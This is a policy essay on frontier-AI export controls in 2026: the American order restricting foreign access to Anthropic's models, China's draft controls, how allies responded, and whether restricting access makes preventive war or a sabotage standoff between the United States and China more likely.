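World Journal's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型 防關鍵技術外流*, citing Reuters, says that MOFCOM had spent the past month discussing restrictions on frontier models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The report came out in July, shortly after the American order, which suggests some influence. Its sources also said that Chinese officials were worried about Mythos's ability to find software flaws. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) describes a similar report in the Financial Times.

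But Chinese officials had an American example to copy well before June 2026. In May 2025 the Chinese think tank 赛迪智库 translated the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, and said it hoped this would help government departments. The translation, *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), is on a MOFCOM website, and MOFCOM says it consulted international practice. The Chinese draft and the Diffusion Rule both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, while the letter to Anthropic contained no compute threshold, so the figure points to the earlier American rule.

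China's growing technical strength may have mattered as much as anything the United States did. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that Beijing favours growth when it feels technologically weak and tightens control when it feels strong. Their argument is mainly about domestic control, but they made it a year before the June order, and Chinese models improved considerably over that year. The argument would also help explain why the draft includes solar power and biomedicine, two fields in which China is strong and that had nothing to do with Anthropic.

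UDN's *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片* presents the draft as retaliation for American chip controls, but gives no evidence of that motive. The June order probably made officials more willing to act and may have affected the timing. Nothing published so far shows that it caused the draft.

### Controlling use and controlling possession

China's draft treats the transfer of the technology as the export, whereas the American letter of June treated foreigners' use of a model as an export.

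An engineering company in Jakarta that relied on Fable 5 in June 2026 would have lost the service that evening, but it could keep using a restricted Chinese model over the internet without a licence. The Chinese rule would apply only if the company wanted the unpublished weights on its own servers, perhaps to keep clients' drawings private.

The Chinese approach is also easier for developers to follow, because a company knows when it sends someone its weights, while Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. But the draft is less useful against a spy with an ordinary account, and it leaves foreigners free to train their own models on a Chinese model's answers.

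The two governments have not always differed in this way. The AI Diffusion Rule also left API access alone, and it was more lenient than China's draft towards open-weight developers, who needed no licence. According to World Journal, China discussed limiting foreigners' use of the most advanced models, as well as exports, at the summer meetings, possibly only for models that had not yet been released. The October draft does not restrict use, but if Beijing later decided to restrict it, a Jakarta company without its own copy of the weights would have no protection.

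## How allies and importing states respond to the risk of being cut off

The June order treated a hospital in Lyon much like a stranger, although France is an American ally. Critics who believe that such restrictions damage relations between friendly states usually reason in four steps:

1. A state that relies on foreign frontier models gives the producer state leverage over it.
2. When the producer state cuts off access once, every dependent state learns that this could happen again.
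3. Dependent states pay for alternatives, even if these are worse or more expensive.
4. They trust the producer state less.

Other countries do depend on the United States and China for frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, which finds that the two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI. All fifty of the top-ranked models also come from them. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that governments and businesses everywhere learned from the order that depending on American AI is a risk.

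Steps three and four are predictions about behaviour, and one could be wrong even if the other is right. A government might resent the producer state but keep buying from it, or pay for a backup while trusting the producer state as much as before. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of competition between states, predicts that some countries will pursue their own AI and others will rely on an ally's.

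### Chokepoints

The reasoning draws on "weaponized interdependence", a theory that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published in 2019. They pointed out that many global networks are lopsided. Users tend to join the network that others already use, so most traffic ends up passing through a few hubs. A government with legal power over a hub can cut an adversary off (the "chokepoint effect") and watch the traffic (the "panopticon effect"). The theory challenges the common hope that trade makes countries less willing to hurt each other because both sides would lose.

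One example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks about international payments. In 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure, and Iran had no comparable network to turn to.

Woodward and Rogoyski think frontier AI fits the theory, although the hub here is a handful of products and the cloud services that deliver them. An American developer can close a foreign ministry's account and can see what the ministry's staff type. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the June order as closing a chokepoint and conclude that "coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it".

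Countries often find it hard to stop relying on a system that another state controls. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, Britain, France and Germany set up a payment channel called INSTEX so that their companies could keep trading with Iran. It completed one transaction and closed in 2023, because few companies would risk American penalties to use it. Foreign AI should be easier to replace in one respect, because a French model works just as well if nobody outside France uses it, whereas a payment network is useless until other banks join.

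### GPS and Galileo

The closest precedent Woodward and Rogoyski give is satellite navigation. The American armed forces run the Global Positioning System (GPS), and until May 2000 they deliberately degraded its civilian signal, which could make a receiver's position wrong by up to 100 metres. The United States then stopped, but kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, Russia restored its older GLONASS network, and China launched BeiDou. Together the three programmes cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski believe the mere possibility of denial drove both allies and rivals to build these systems.

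The dates partly support them. European governments approved the main development money for Galileo in March 2002, almost two years after the United States stopped degrading civilian GPS signals, so they were not simply buying the accuracy it had withheld. They also went ahead despite the Pentagon's objections.

But Galileo was also an industrial project. The European Commission promised jobs and a share of a growing market for receivers and services. President Jacques Chirac of France warned that without Galileo, Europeans would become scientific and technological vassals of the United States, and then industrial and economic ones.

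Galileo's financing helps to separate the desire for independence from the desire for revenue. The original plan relied on private companies to pay for much of the satellite navigation system and earn the money back from users. It collapsed in 2007, partly because GPS was free, and European governments took over the cost. Investors who cared only about revenue had left, so the governments must have wanted something else. They wanted independence from the United States, but they also wanted contracts for European aerospace companies, and member states argued over who would host the control centres.

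Galileo probably would not have survived its commercial failure without Europe's fear of being denied GPS, but that fear was not enough on its own. Canada and Australia had the same reason to worry but kept using GPS, and Japan built a regional system that mainly supplements it. Besides this fear, Europe had a large aerospace industry.

Galileo caused a quarrel among allies, but in 2004 the United States and the European Union agreed to make GPS and Galileo signals compatible, and ordinary phones now use both. Galileo began service in December 2016, about 17 years after the Commission had proposed it. It was still useful because satellite navigation changes slowly. A European frontier model that arrived even two years late would be far behind, and Europe would have to pay again for its successor.

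### Macron's warning at the G7

G7 leaders met at Évian in France three days after the order. National Law Review reports that President Emmanuel Macron, at a lunch with President Trump and the heads of several AI companies, warned that if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off ...", this would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them.

Macron supported keeping frontier models from authoritarian governments, but wanted democracies to do so together, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026), a reprinted Associated Press report. He called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the models' dangers, but described their reaction as "strictly nationalist". He also said that France would spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down.

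Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi shared Macron's concern and said democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect critical infrastructure. Several delegations asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about "trusted partner" status for countries and companies, but the summit ended without an agreement.

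The order cut allies off from Mythos 5, a model Anthropic had given to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. Clubic reports that the programme had about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, including France, Germany, Japan, India and Australia, and that all of them had Mythos 5. Anthropic says it had given the model to only a small number of partners. Many of the others were probably still using the earlier Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover.

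Allies' unequal access to frontier AI was still an issue in early July, days before the NATO summit in Ankara. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected the argument to stay in informal conversations. That would suggest that allied governments were annoyed enough to complain, but not to raise a formal dispute within the alliance.

### Plans from before June and changes after it

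Many projects that commentators present as responses to the order began before it. The European Commission published its technology sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter. According to RUSI, the package includes a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act to expand Europe's infrastructure for frontier AI. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) describes the order as "yet another boost" for this agenda, which seems about right. Ten months before the order, *From consumers to code* (2025), from the Swiss business school IMD, had already urged leaders to be wary of relying on American AI.

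The British plans also predated the order. The government's Sovereign AI Unit began a £500 million investment phase in April 2026. RUSI reports that an industry coalition including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced "Britain's first 'fully sovereign frontier AI model'" at about the time of the order. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing a source dated 9 June, describe what may be the same project, an open-weight model that a British consortium was already building on a public supercomputer in Bristol.

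The same is true of much of Asia and the Global South. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a regional model for Latin America, in February 2026. Singapore moved its SEA-LION model to an Alibaba base model in 2025, and researchers in the United Arab Emirates built K2 Think on one the same year.

Graylin and Rosenwasser read three announcements made after the order as direct responses to it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". But a model like GLM-5.2 takes more than a day to train, so the order cannot explain why these developers began work, though it did give them a selling point and may have affected when they released their models.

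Macron's promise of more money is more likely to reflect a real change, though the Associated Press report gives no amount. Another possible sign is a post in which Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". Palantir depends on the American government for business, so it had little to gain from saying this unless customers were already asking about it.

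Other governments moved closer to the United States. In November 2026 Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) from VOA, the American government's broadcaster. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) adds that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

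The declaration covers chips, ports, energy and the theft of technology. A government gives up little by signing it and can still pay for a backup model. Even so, a serious loss of trust should have made at least some of these governments reluctant to tie their supply chains more closely to the United States five months after the order. Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that Australia's security agencies were among those shut out of Mythos. Yet Australia is now one of a few countries where Anthropic is considering building data centres to train its models.

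### Did customers move to open-weight models?

CEPA writes that European and Asian customers now look to "less erratic sources" of AI, but gives no figures. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser who knows the field well, forecast two weeks after the order that much of the world would prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin" (Axios, *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026).

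The figure critics quote most comes from OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests on to many models and counts the tokens. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent in 2026. They describe the 61 per cent as a share of usage among the top models, but National Law Review describes it as a share of all tokens on the platform, so it is unclear what the figure measures.

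Its customers are also unusual because they are mostly developers, who can switch models easily and have a reason to look for the cheapest. The count excludes people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, large companies with their own contracts, and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines. Most importantly, Graylin and Rosenwasser published the figure on 1 July, so an order issued on 12 June can have contributed very little to a rise that took about eighteen months.

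Download counts are similarly unreliable as a measure of use. National Law Review reports more than a billion downloads for Alibaba's Qwen models, which also form the base of about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. But a bank that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers with it adds less to the count than an enthusiast who downloads it ten times and never uses it.

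Price is a simpler explanation for much of the growth. According to Gordon (2026), a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5, about 14 times as much. American start-ups, which were not the target of an order against foreigners, also use open-weight models heavily. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey of founders backed by Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, in which nearly half of the companies that replied ran most of their work on such models. The survey comes from a lobby group that wants open models to stay available, so the share may be too high, but these companies were probably not worried about being cut off because of their nationality.

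Investors did react to events in June. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026) reports that shares in Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, rose by as much as 48 per cent after it released GLM-5.2. Some of that rise probably reflected the model's quality. Measuring the effect of the order itself would require comparing foreign customers' monthly spending in each country before and after June, but the developers who hold those records have not published them.

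### Losing access as a cyber risk

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that losing access to a frontier model can leave a country less able to defend itself. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one 18 months earlier, and that a full attempt cost about £65. Attackers can get this help by opening ordinary accounts under false names or by downloading open weights. An order that excludes foreigners therefore blocks a Danish power company that signs up under its real name more reliably than it blocks a spy. The excluded country must then defend itself against AI-assisted attacks without comparable tools.

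The tools do help defenders. In July 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and the developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite an IBM study in which organisations that made extensive use of AI and automation in security saved more than $2 million per breach on average. This is weaker evidence, because companies that can afford such tools may also have better security in other ways.

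They concede that the danger lies mostly in the future, because most intrusions still exploit basic security failings. They believe a poor country would get more protection today by fixing these than by training a model. Much defensive work, such as sorting through logs or deciding which patches to install first, doesn't need a frontier model. They give no example of an attack that succeeded because of the June order.

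The case for giving allies access to frontier models is strongest for a few hundred specialised organisations and much weaker for the general public. A hospital that has not changed its default passwords loses little if it cannot use Mythos 5. The loss is greater for a national cyber agency that has already dealt with basic security, because it is looking for unknown flaws that only the best models find.

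### What a dependent state can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski think that almost no country outside the United States and China can build a frontier model and then keep up. They estimate that training one now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and expect that to rise to between one and three billion by late 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, compared with about five megawatts for Isambard-AI, the British supercomputer in Bristol.

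They suggest that smaller states buy more limited kinds of control:

| What the state buys | What it protects against | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Its own computers, running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | A foreign government cutting off access | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Legal control over data, with the power to audit AI systems | Foreigners seeing sensitive information | Modest, mostly legal and administrative |
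| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Developers ignoring a small market | Less than $10 million per model |
| Independent testing and trained staff | Being unable to judge or operate a model | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

These are rough estimates, but even the most expensive item costs far less than staying at the frontier. Only the first item would have helped in June, and it requires preparation. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, so a ministry that has saved the weights but lacks the chips has no working backup. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights domestically, keep enough chips to run them, and practise switching to the backup.

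Most "sovereign" projects still depend on one of the two producers. In the CNAS index, about 70 per cent of the projects involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. South Korea has tried to be stricter. According to National Law Review, it reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national model programme for using components that others had trained.

Some states have responded to dependence by accepting the producer's terms. The United Arab Emirates agreed to American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, and in return secured a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. The deal is hard to reconcile with the claim that leverage drives customers away, but it may be unusual, since few countries have as much money to offer or are as willing to choose between the United States and China.

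Because alternatives are hard to build, a wave of expensive national frontier models is unlikely, which weakens step three of the destabilisation argument. But a country without an alternative may resent its dependence more than a country that has one, and any loss of trust would then show in votes and negotiations rather than in purchases.

### Was access really back within three weeks?

Defenders of the order can point out that it lasted 18 days and that the government responded to its critics. Companies lose other services for days at a time without reconsidering their foreign ties.

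Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes Fable 5 as available to the public worldwide from 1 July. Foreign defenders who wanted Mythos 5 had to wait longer. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July, National Law Review still described Mythos 5 as limited to approved American institutions. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that it was also unclear how anyone joined that group.

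Woodward and Rogoyski expect the government to do something similar again, because "instruments, once demonstrated, tend to be reused". In late September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to stop giving new models to UK AISI, the British institute that had tested Fable 5's guardrails before launch. Officials said the United States should test American companies' models first. Anthropic then limited the institute's access to its new Mythos 5.1. By 12 October the White House had changed its mind, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which summarises reports in the Telegraph and Politico.

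This was a request to companies rather than an export control, and it again lasted only a few weeks. Britain is among the closest American allies, and its institute had been helping to make American models safer. If Britain could lose access without warning, less favoured countries have good reason to keep a backup, though an optimist could conclude that allies who complain get their access back. Britain still signed the supply-chain declaration a month later.

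### Chinese models as insurance

A government that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever the developer decides. Three months before the June order, Grogan (2026) argued in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that this makes open weights the best instrument of sovereign control.

That holds for the model a government already has, but it does not guarantee access to the next one. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and China's draft catalogue would let Beijing hold back new releases of the largest models by withholding licences. Compliance Week had already pointed out that Beijing would need to add little to its existing rules to restrict releases. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that Beijing might do so if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

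The United States could also limit the use of open-weight models as insurance against being cut off. In July 2026, after reports that the Trump administration was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, a group representing 179 founders and companies wrote to Lutnick and the White House asking them to preserve American developers' access to these models. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and should not depend on a few closed ones. An American restriction would leave copies in Jakarta or Warsaw intact, but it could stop American cloud companies from running the models for customers there, many of whom have no chips of their own.

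## Whether restrictions make conflict between rivals more likely

A ministry in Jakarta that fears losing access to an American model can keep a Chinese one as a backup. China has less need of a backup because it builds frontier models itself. Critics of restrictions worry instead that officials in Beijing might take a refusal of access as proof that the United States wants to dominate China. Those officials might also expect China's position to worsen every year and decide that a confrontation now would be less dangerous than one later. Political scientists have long studied both reactions as causes of war, though many of the best-known cases predate nuclear weapons.

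### The security dilemma

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the best-known account of the security dilemma in 1978. No higher authority can make states keep their promises, so each has to protect itself, and many of the steps it takes make other states less safe. If a country builds tanks because it is afraid, its neighbour sees the tanks but can't tell that fear was the reason, so it builds its own. Both may end up in more danger, although neither wanted to attack.

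According to Jervis, the danger depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A line of fortresses alarms few neighbours because it can't move. The danger is greatest when the same equipment serves both purposes and attackers have the advantage.

Frontier AI can be used for both defence and attack. The blog TechnoLlama points out that finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair or exploit it. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors could verify a limit on AI only by looking into a state's military and economic secrets. When the United States let American power companies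 use Mythos 5 in June 2026, Chinese officials had no way to know whether American intelligence officers were using it against Chinese power companies.

Chinese officials seem to see American restrictions as hostile. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the first formal talks on AI risk, held in Switzerland in 2024. Four people who attended said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

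It is harder to show that denial speeds up the rival's programme. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes the Chinese developer DeepSeek's performance to better memory management and synthetic training data, which reduced its need for the most advanced chips. Chip controls gave Chinese developers a strong reason to look for such savings, and gave the Chinese chip designer Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. But China had set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main American controls. As with the British bomb, denial affected a programme that already existed. More effort also does not necessarily mean faster progress, and Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind on average.

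### Trade expectations and the 1941 oil embargo

Some people hope that trade prevents war, while others fear that dependence on foreign supplies tempts a state to seize what it needs. The American political scientist Dale Copeland argued in 1996 that either can be right, depending on whether the dependent state expects trade to continue. If it does, it has a good reason to keep the peace, but a state that expects to be cut off may fight while it still can, even if trade is flourishing today.

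Japan in 1941 is the standard example. It had been at war in China since 1937 and bought roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. President Roosevelt responded by freezing Japanese assets, and the British and Dutch authorities did the same. Japanese buyers needed American permission to pay for oil, and in practice they did not get it. Japan had reserves for perhaps two years, and less if it went to war. Naval leaders who had been wary of fighting the United States began to argue that their fleet would soon lack the fuel to fight. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and invaded Southeast Asia.

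Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a complete embargo. Jonathan Utley argues that he wanted to let some oil through, but that Dean Acheson and other officials blocked the payments. By the time Roosevelt learned of this, relaxing the policy would have looked like weakness. Waldo Heinrichs sees a more deliberate policy, partly meant to discourage Japan from attacking the Soviet Union, which Germany had invaded in June. If Utley is right, the officials who handled the payments turned a flexible control into a ban, which is a risk with any system of discretionary licences.

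Historians also disagree about how much the embargo mattered. On 2 July, before the freeze, Japan's leaders had agreed to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. They knew that an American shipbuilding programme begun in 1940 would leave their navy far behind within a few years. The embargo made the decision urgent, but Japan would not have faced the embargo without its war of conquest in China.

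The comparison between oil and AI models is weak in several ways. A model does not get used up as oil does. China does not depend on American models to run its armed forces. Japan could hope to capture oilfields, but an army can't obtain the next version of a model such as Claude by occupying territory.

Chips are a closer match, because the most advanced ones come from factories in Taiwan, which China claims. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI using Taiwanese chips, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not. An invasion probably wouldn't give China working factories, since they need foreign machines, materials and engineers. But it could deprive the United States of chips, which might be reason enough to invade for a government that feared falling permanently behind.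 The essay gives no evidence that Chinese leaders have considered this, and says they had probably not thought through the idea of a decisive American lead.

Copeland's theory implies that a permanent ban is more dangerous than a restriction that has an end date or that officials have loosened before, because the ban gives the other side no hope of future trade and so no reason to wait. The American decision in January 2026 to consider sales of H200 chips to China case by case may therefore have made the remaining controls less dangerous, regardless of its effect on Chinese computing power.

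### A model of preventive war

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared, and some division of the disputed goods should leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that neither side can commit to keeping the bargain. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that this happens when power shifts quickly and by a large amount.

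Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. One has lost access to its rival's technology and would win a war with probability p₁ in the first period and p₂ in the second. War reduces its payoff by c in each period the war affects. If it attacks in the first period, the war settles who gets the prize in both periods, so its expected payoff is 2(p₁ − c).

If the state waits, the most its rival can offer is the whole prize for the first period, which is 1. In the second period the rival will offer only just enough to prevent a war, p₂ − c. It might like to promise more today, but nobody could make it keep that promise once it had become stronger. The denied state therefore attacks if:

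2(p₁ − c) > 1 + (p₂ − c)

Suppose a state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war now (p₁ = 0.7) and fighting would cause it losses of 0.1 (c = 0.1). Attacking is then worth 1.2, and waiting is worth 0.9 + p₂, where p₂ is its chance of winning later. The state attacks if p₂ is below 0.3. If it expects its chance of winning to fall to 60 per cent, it will accept a deal, but if it expects a fall to 25 per cent, it will fight.

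These numbers are only illustrative, but the argument does require denial to cause a large loss of power. If the United States would have pulled ahead anyway, the restriction causes only the additional loss, and a lead of a few months in AI does not by itself cut a country's chance of winning a war by more than half. The denied state must also be in a strong position now. If it is only evenly matched, with p₁ = 0.5, war is worth 0.8 to it, less than the whole prize for a single period, so the rival can always offer it enough to prevent war.

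The shift also has to last. Over ten periods with the same costs, an evenly matched state would attack if it expected its chance of winning to fall below about 43 per cent and stay there. Even a modest permanent decline is therefore dangerous when the future is long. But if the denied state expects to catch up within a year, its rival's advantage lasts for only a small part of that time, and it loses much less by waiting.

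Nuclear weapons raise the cost of war, c. In the two-period example, raising c to 0.2 makes war worth exactly 1, which the state can get by waiting, however weak it expects to become, because it can always give in later rather than fight a losing war. Over a longer future, the cost would have to be higher to prevent an attack, but a nuclear exchange would cost far more than anything in the example.

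In a later chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that AI will let one nuclear power disarm another. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at about the same time, in an operation it could never rehearse. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a state from smuggling bombs into its enemy's cities in advance. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its weapons protect it from invasion by far richer states. If Fearon is right, falling behind in AI would leave China poorer and weaker in many ways but still able to deter an attack on its territory.

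Fearon's argument applies better to threats to a country's survival than to smaller disputes. He accepts that nuclear powers can still fight over interests they care about intensely, such as Taiwan. AI might also lead states to build more weapons to protect their ability to retaliate. Powell describes how such spending can itself cause war, because a state may prefer to fight if removing a threat would be less of a burden than deterring it for ever. Chip and model restrictions could make deterrence more expensive for a rival trying to keep up, though no estimate shows that either country is near the point where it would prefer to fight.

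### Hidden capabilities and miscalculation

Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states know things about their own strength that they have reason to hide. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence, but explaining its plans would have helped Russia counter them, and the Russians would not have believed mere boasts. Russia therefore underestimated Japan and refused to compromise.

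Restricting access to a model can leave rival governments less certain of what it can do. When a developer sells a model worldwide, foreign governments can test it and see what it fails to do. If only approved American organisations may use it, Chinese analysts have to rely on spies, leaks and the developer's claims. In her chapter of the 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty before human-level AI arrives is more dangerous than the arrival itself, and that faster and more open development might therefore make conflict less likely. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that rapid development is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety.

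A government can reduce this uncertainty without sharing the model. When UK AISI published the success rates of Mythos Preview in simulated attacks, foreign officials learned a good deal about it. Such reports can't cover every secret military use, but they can correct the belief that a restricted model is a weapon nobody could survive. They could also confirm a rival's fears if the results were alarming enough.

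### "Superintelligence Strategy" and the threat of sabotage

The most influential recent argument that an AI lead could cause conflict is "Superintelligence Strategy", which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. They expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental work. It might secretly spoil a training run, attack a data centre's computers or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

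The strategy also recommends restrictions to keep dangerous AI capabilities and advanced chips away from rogue actors such as terrorists, who might use them to make biological weapons, and it calls for the United States to stay competitive. These aims are compatible if the target is a terrorist group, which can't bomb an American data centre, but less so if the same restrictions leave a nuclear power afraid of being dominated.

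Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, come close to making the critics' case against denial. They write that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models. By that reasoning, better security at American developers could make war more likely. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also note that China could stay competitive by stealing model weights. Few governments would leave their most dangerous technology easy to steal to keep the peace, especially as criminals could use the same weaknesses.

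Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which is an obvious reason to attack. A state might misjudge its rival's progress, and a rebuilt data centre could resume the work. Sabotage could also lead to a much larger war. The 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might think it safer to risk American dominance than to attack.

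Another critique, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), argues that governments would find it harder to follow a rival's progress than the strategy assumes. The RAND researcher Michael Mazarr co-wrote an early critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). His later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for signs that it must strike.

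Hendrycks and Khoja answer that many of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. Governments already spy on each other's AI projects and prepare cyberattacks. Discussing limits in advance and agreeing on ways to verify them would at least make those attacks less likely to start by mistake. They say that AI systems designing their successors without human involvement should count as a warning. They expect this process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also point out that deterrence can work without a precise threshold, since the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response.

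The reply is a fair argument for talking about limits, but it does not solve the problem of hidden progress, and it depends on AI projects staying vulnerable to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, which told agencies to help developers protect their models and data centres, is a step towards such resistance.

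Both sides of the dispute over sabotage agree that the danger comes from a large gap in capability. Denying China one model for a few months does not create such a gap, so the dispute matters less for export policy than it may seem. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so neither country would face a single moment of defeat, and he reports that Chinese experts do not see such a moment approaching. If AI begins to improve itself much faster than people can follow, as Hendrycks and Khoja think possible, a lead of months could become decisive, and denying China a model would be far more provocative than it is now.

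RAND researchers have proposed ways to reduce the danger without threats. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while making their own infrastructure hard to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) puts resilience ahead of both racing and restricting progress. In the 2025 collection, Karl Mueller lists technology-sharing agreements among the ways to make peace more attractive than a preventive strike. A state that shared some civilian models could still keep its most dangerous cyber tools to itself.

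### When sharing is more dangerous than denial

Sharing can also shift power. Powell discusses disputes in which a concession today makes the other side stronger tomorrow and leads to new demands, as with Czechoslovakia in 1938. A state that hands over the weights of a powerful military model makes a lasting concession of this kind. In the two-period example, the state whose chances fall from 70 to 25 per cent could equally be one that shared too much.

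Denying a rival an offensive AI tool can also make war less likely in a crisis. Fearon shows that a peaceful bargain can hold only if the advantage of striking first is smaller than the combined cost of war to both sides. For example, two evenly matched states might each lose 0.1 of the value of what they dispute by fighting, while an AI cyber tool adds 0.15 to the chance of winning for a state that strikes first with it. If both states have the tool, each has a 0.65 chance of winning if it strikes first and a 0.35 chance if its rival does. That gap of 0.3 exceeds the combined cost of 0.2, so no peaceful bargain can hold. If only one state has the tool, the gap is 0.15 and a bargain remains possible.

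| Who has the tool | Owner's chance if it strikes first | Owner's chance if the other strikes first | Difference | Can a bargain hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both states | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 | No, the difference is above 0.20 |
| One state | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 | Yes, on terms that favour the owner |

These figures are also invented, but they illustrate how equal access to a dangerous tool can be less stable than unequal access, because each side fears that the other will use it first. Under unequal access, the state denied the tool gets a worse bargain, but both states still prefer that bargain to war. This argument supports withholding tools for breaking into military networks, but not models used mostly for writing letters and checking spreadsheets. It holds only until the other side builds a similar tool.

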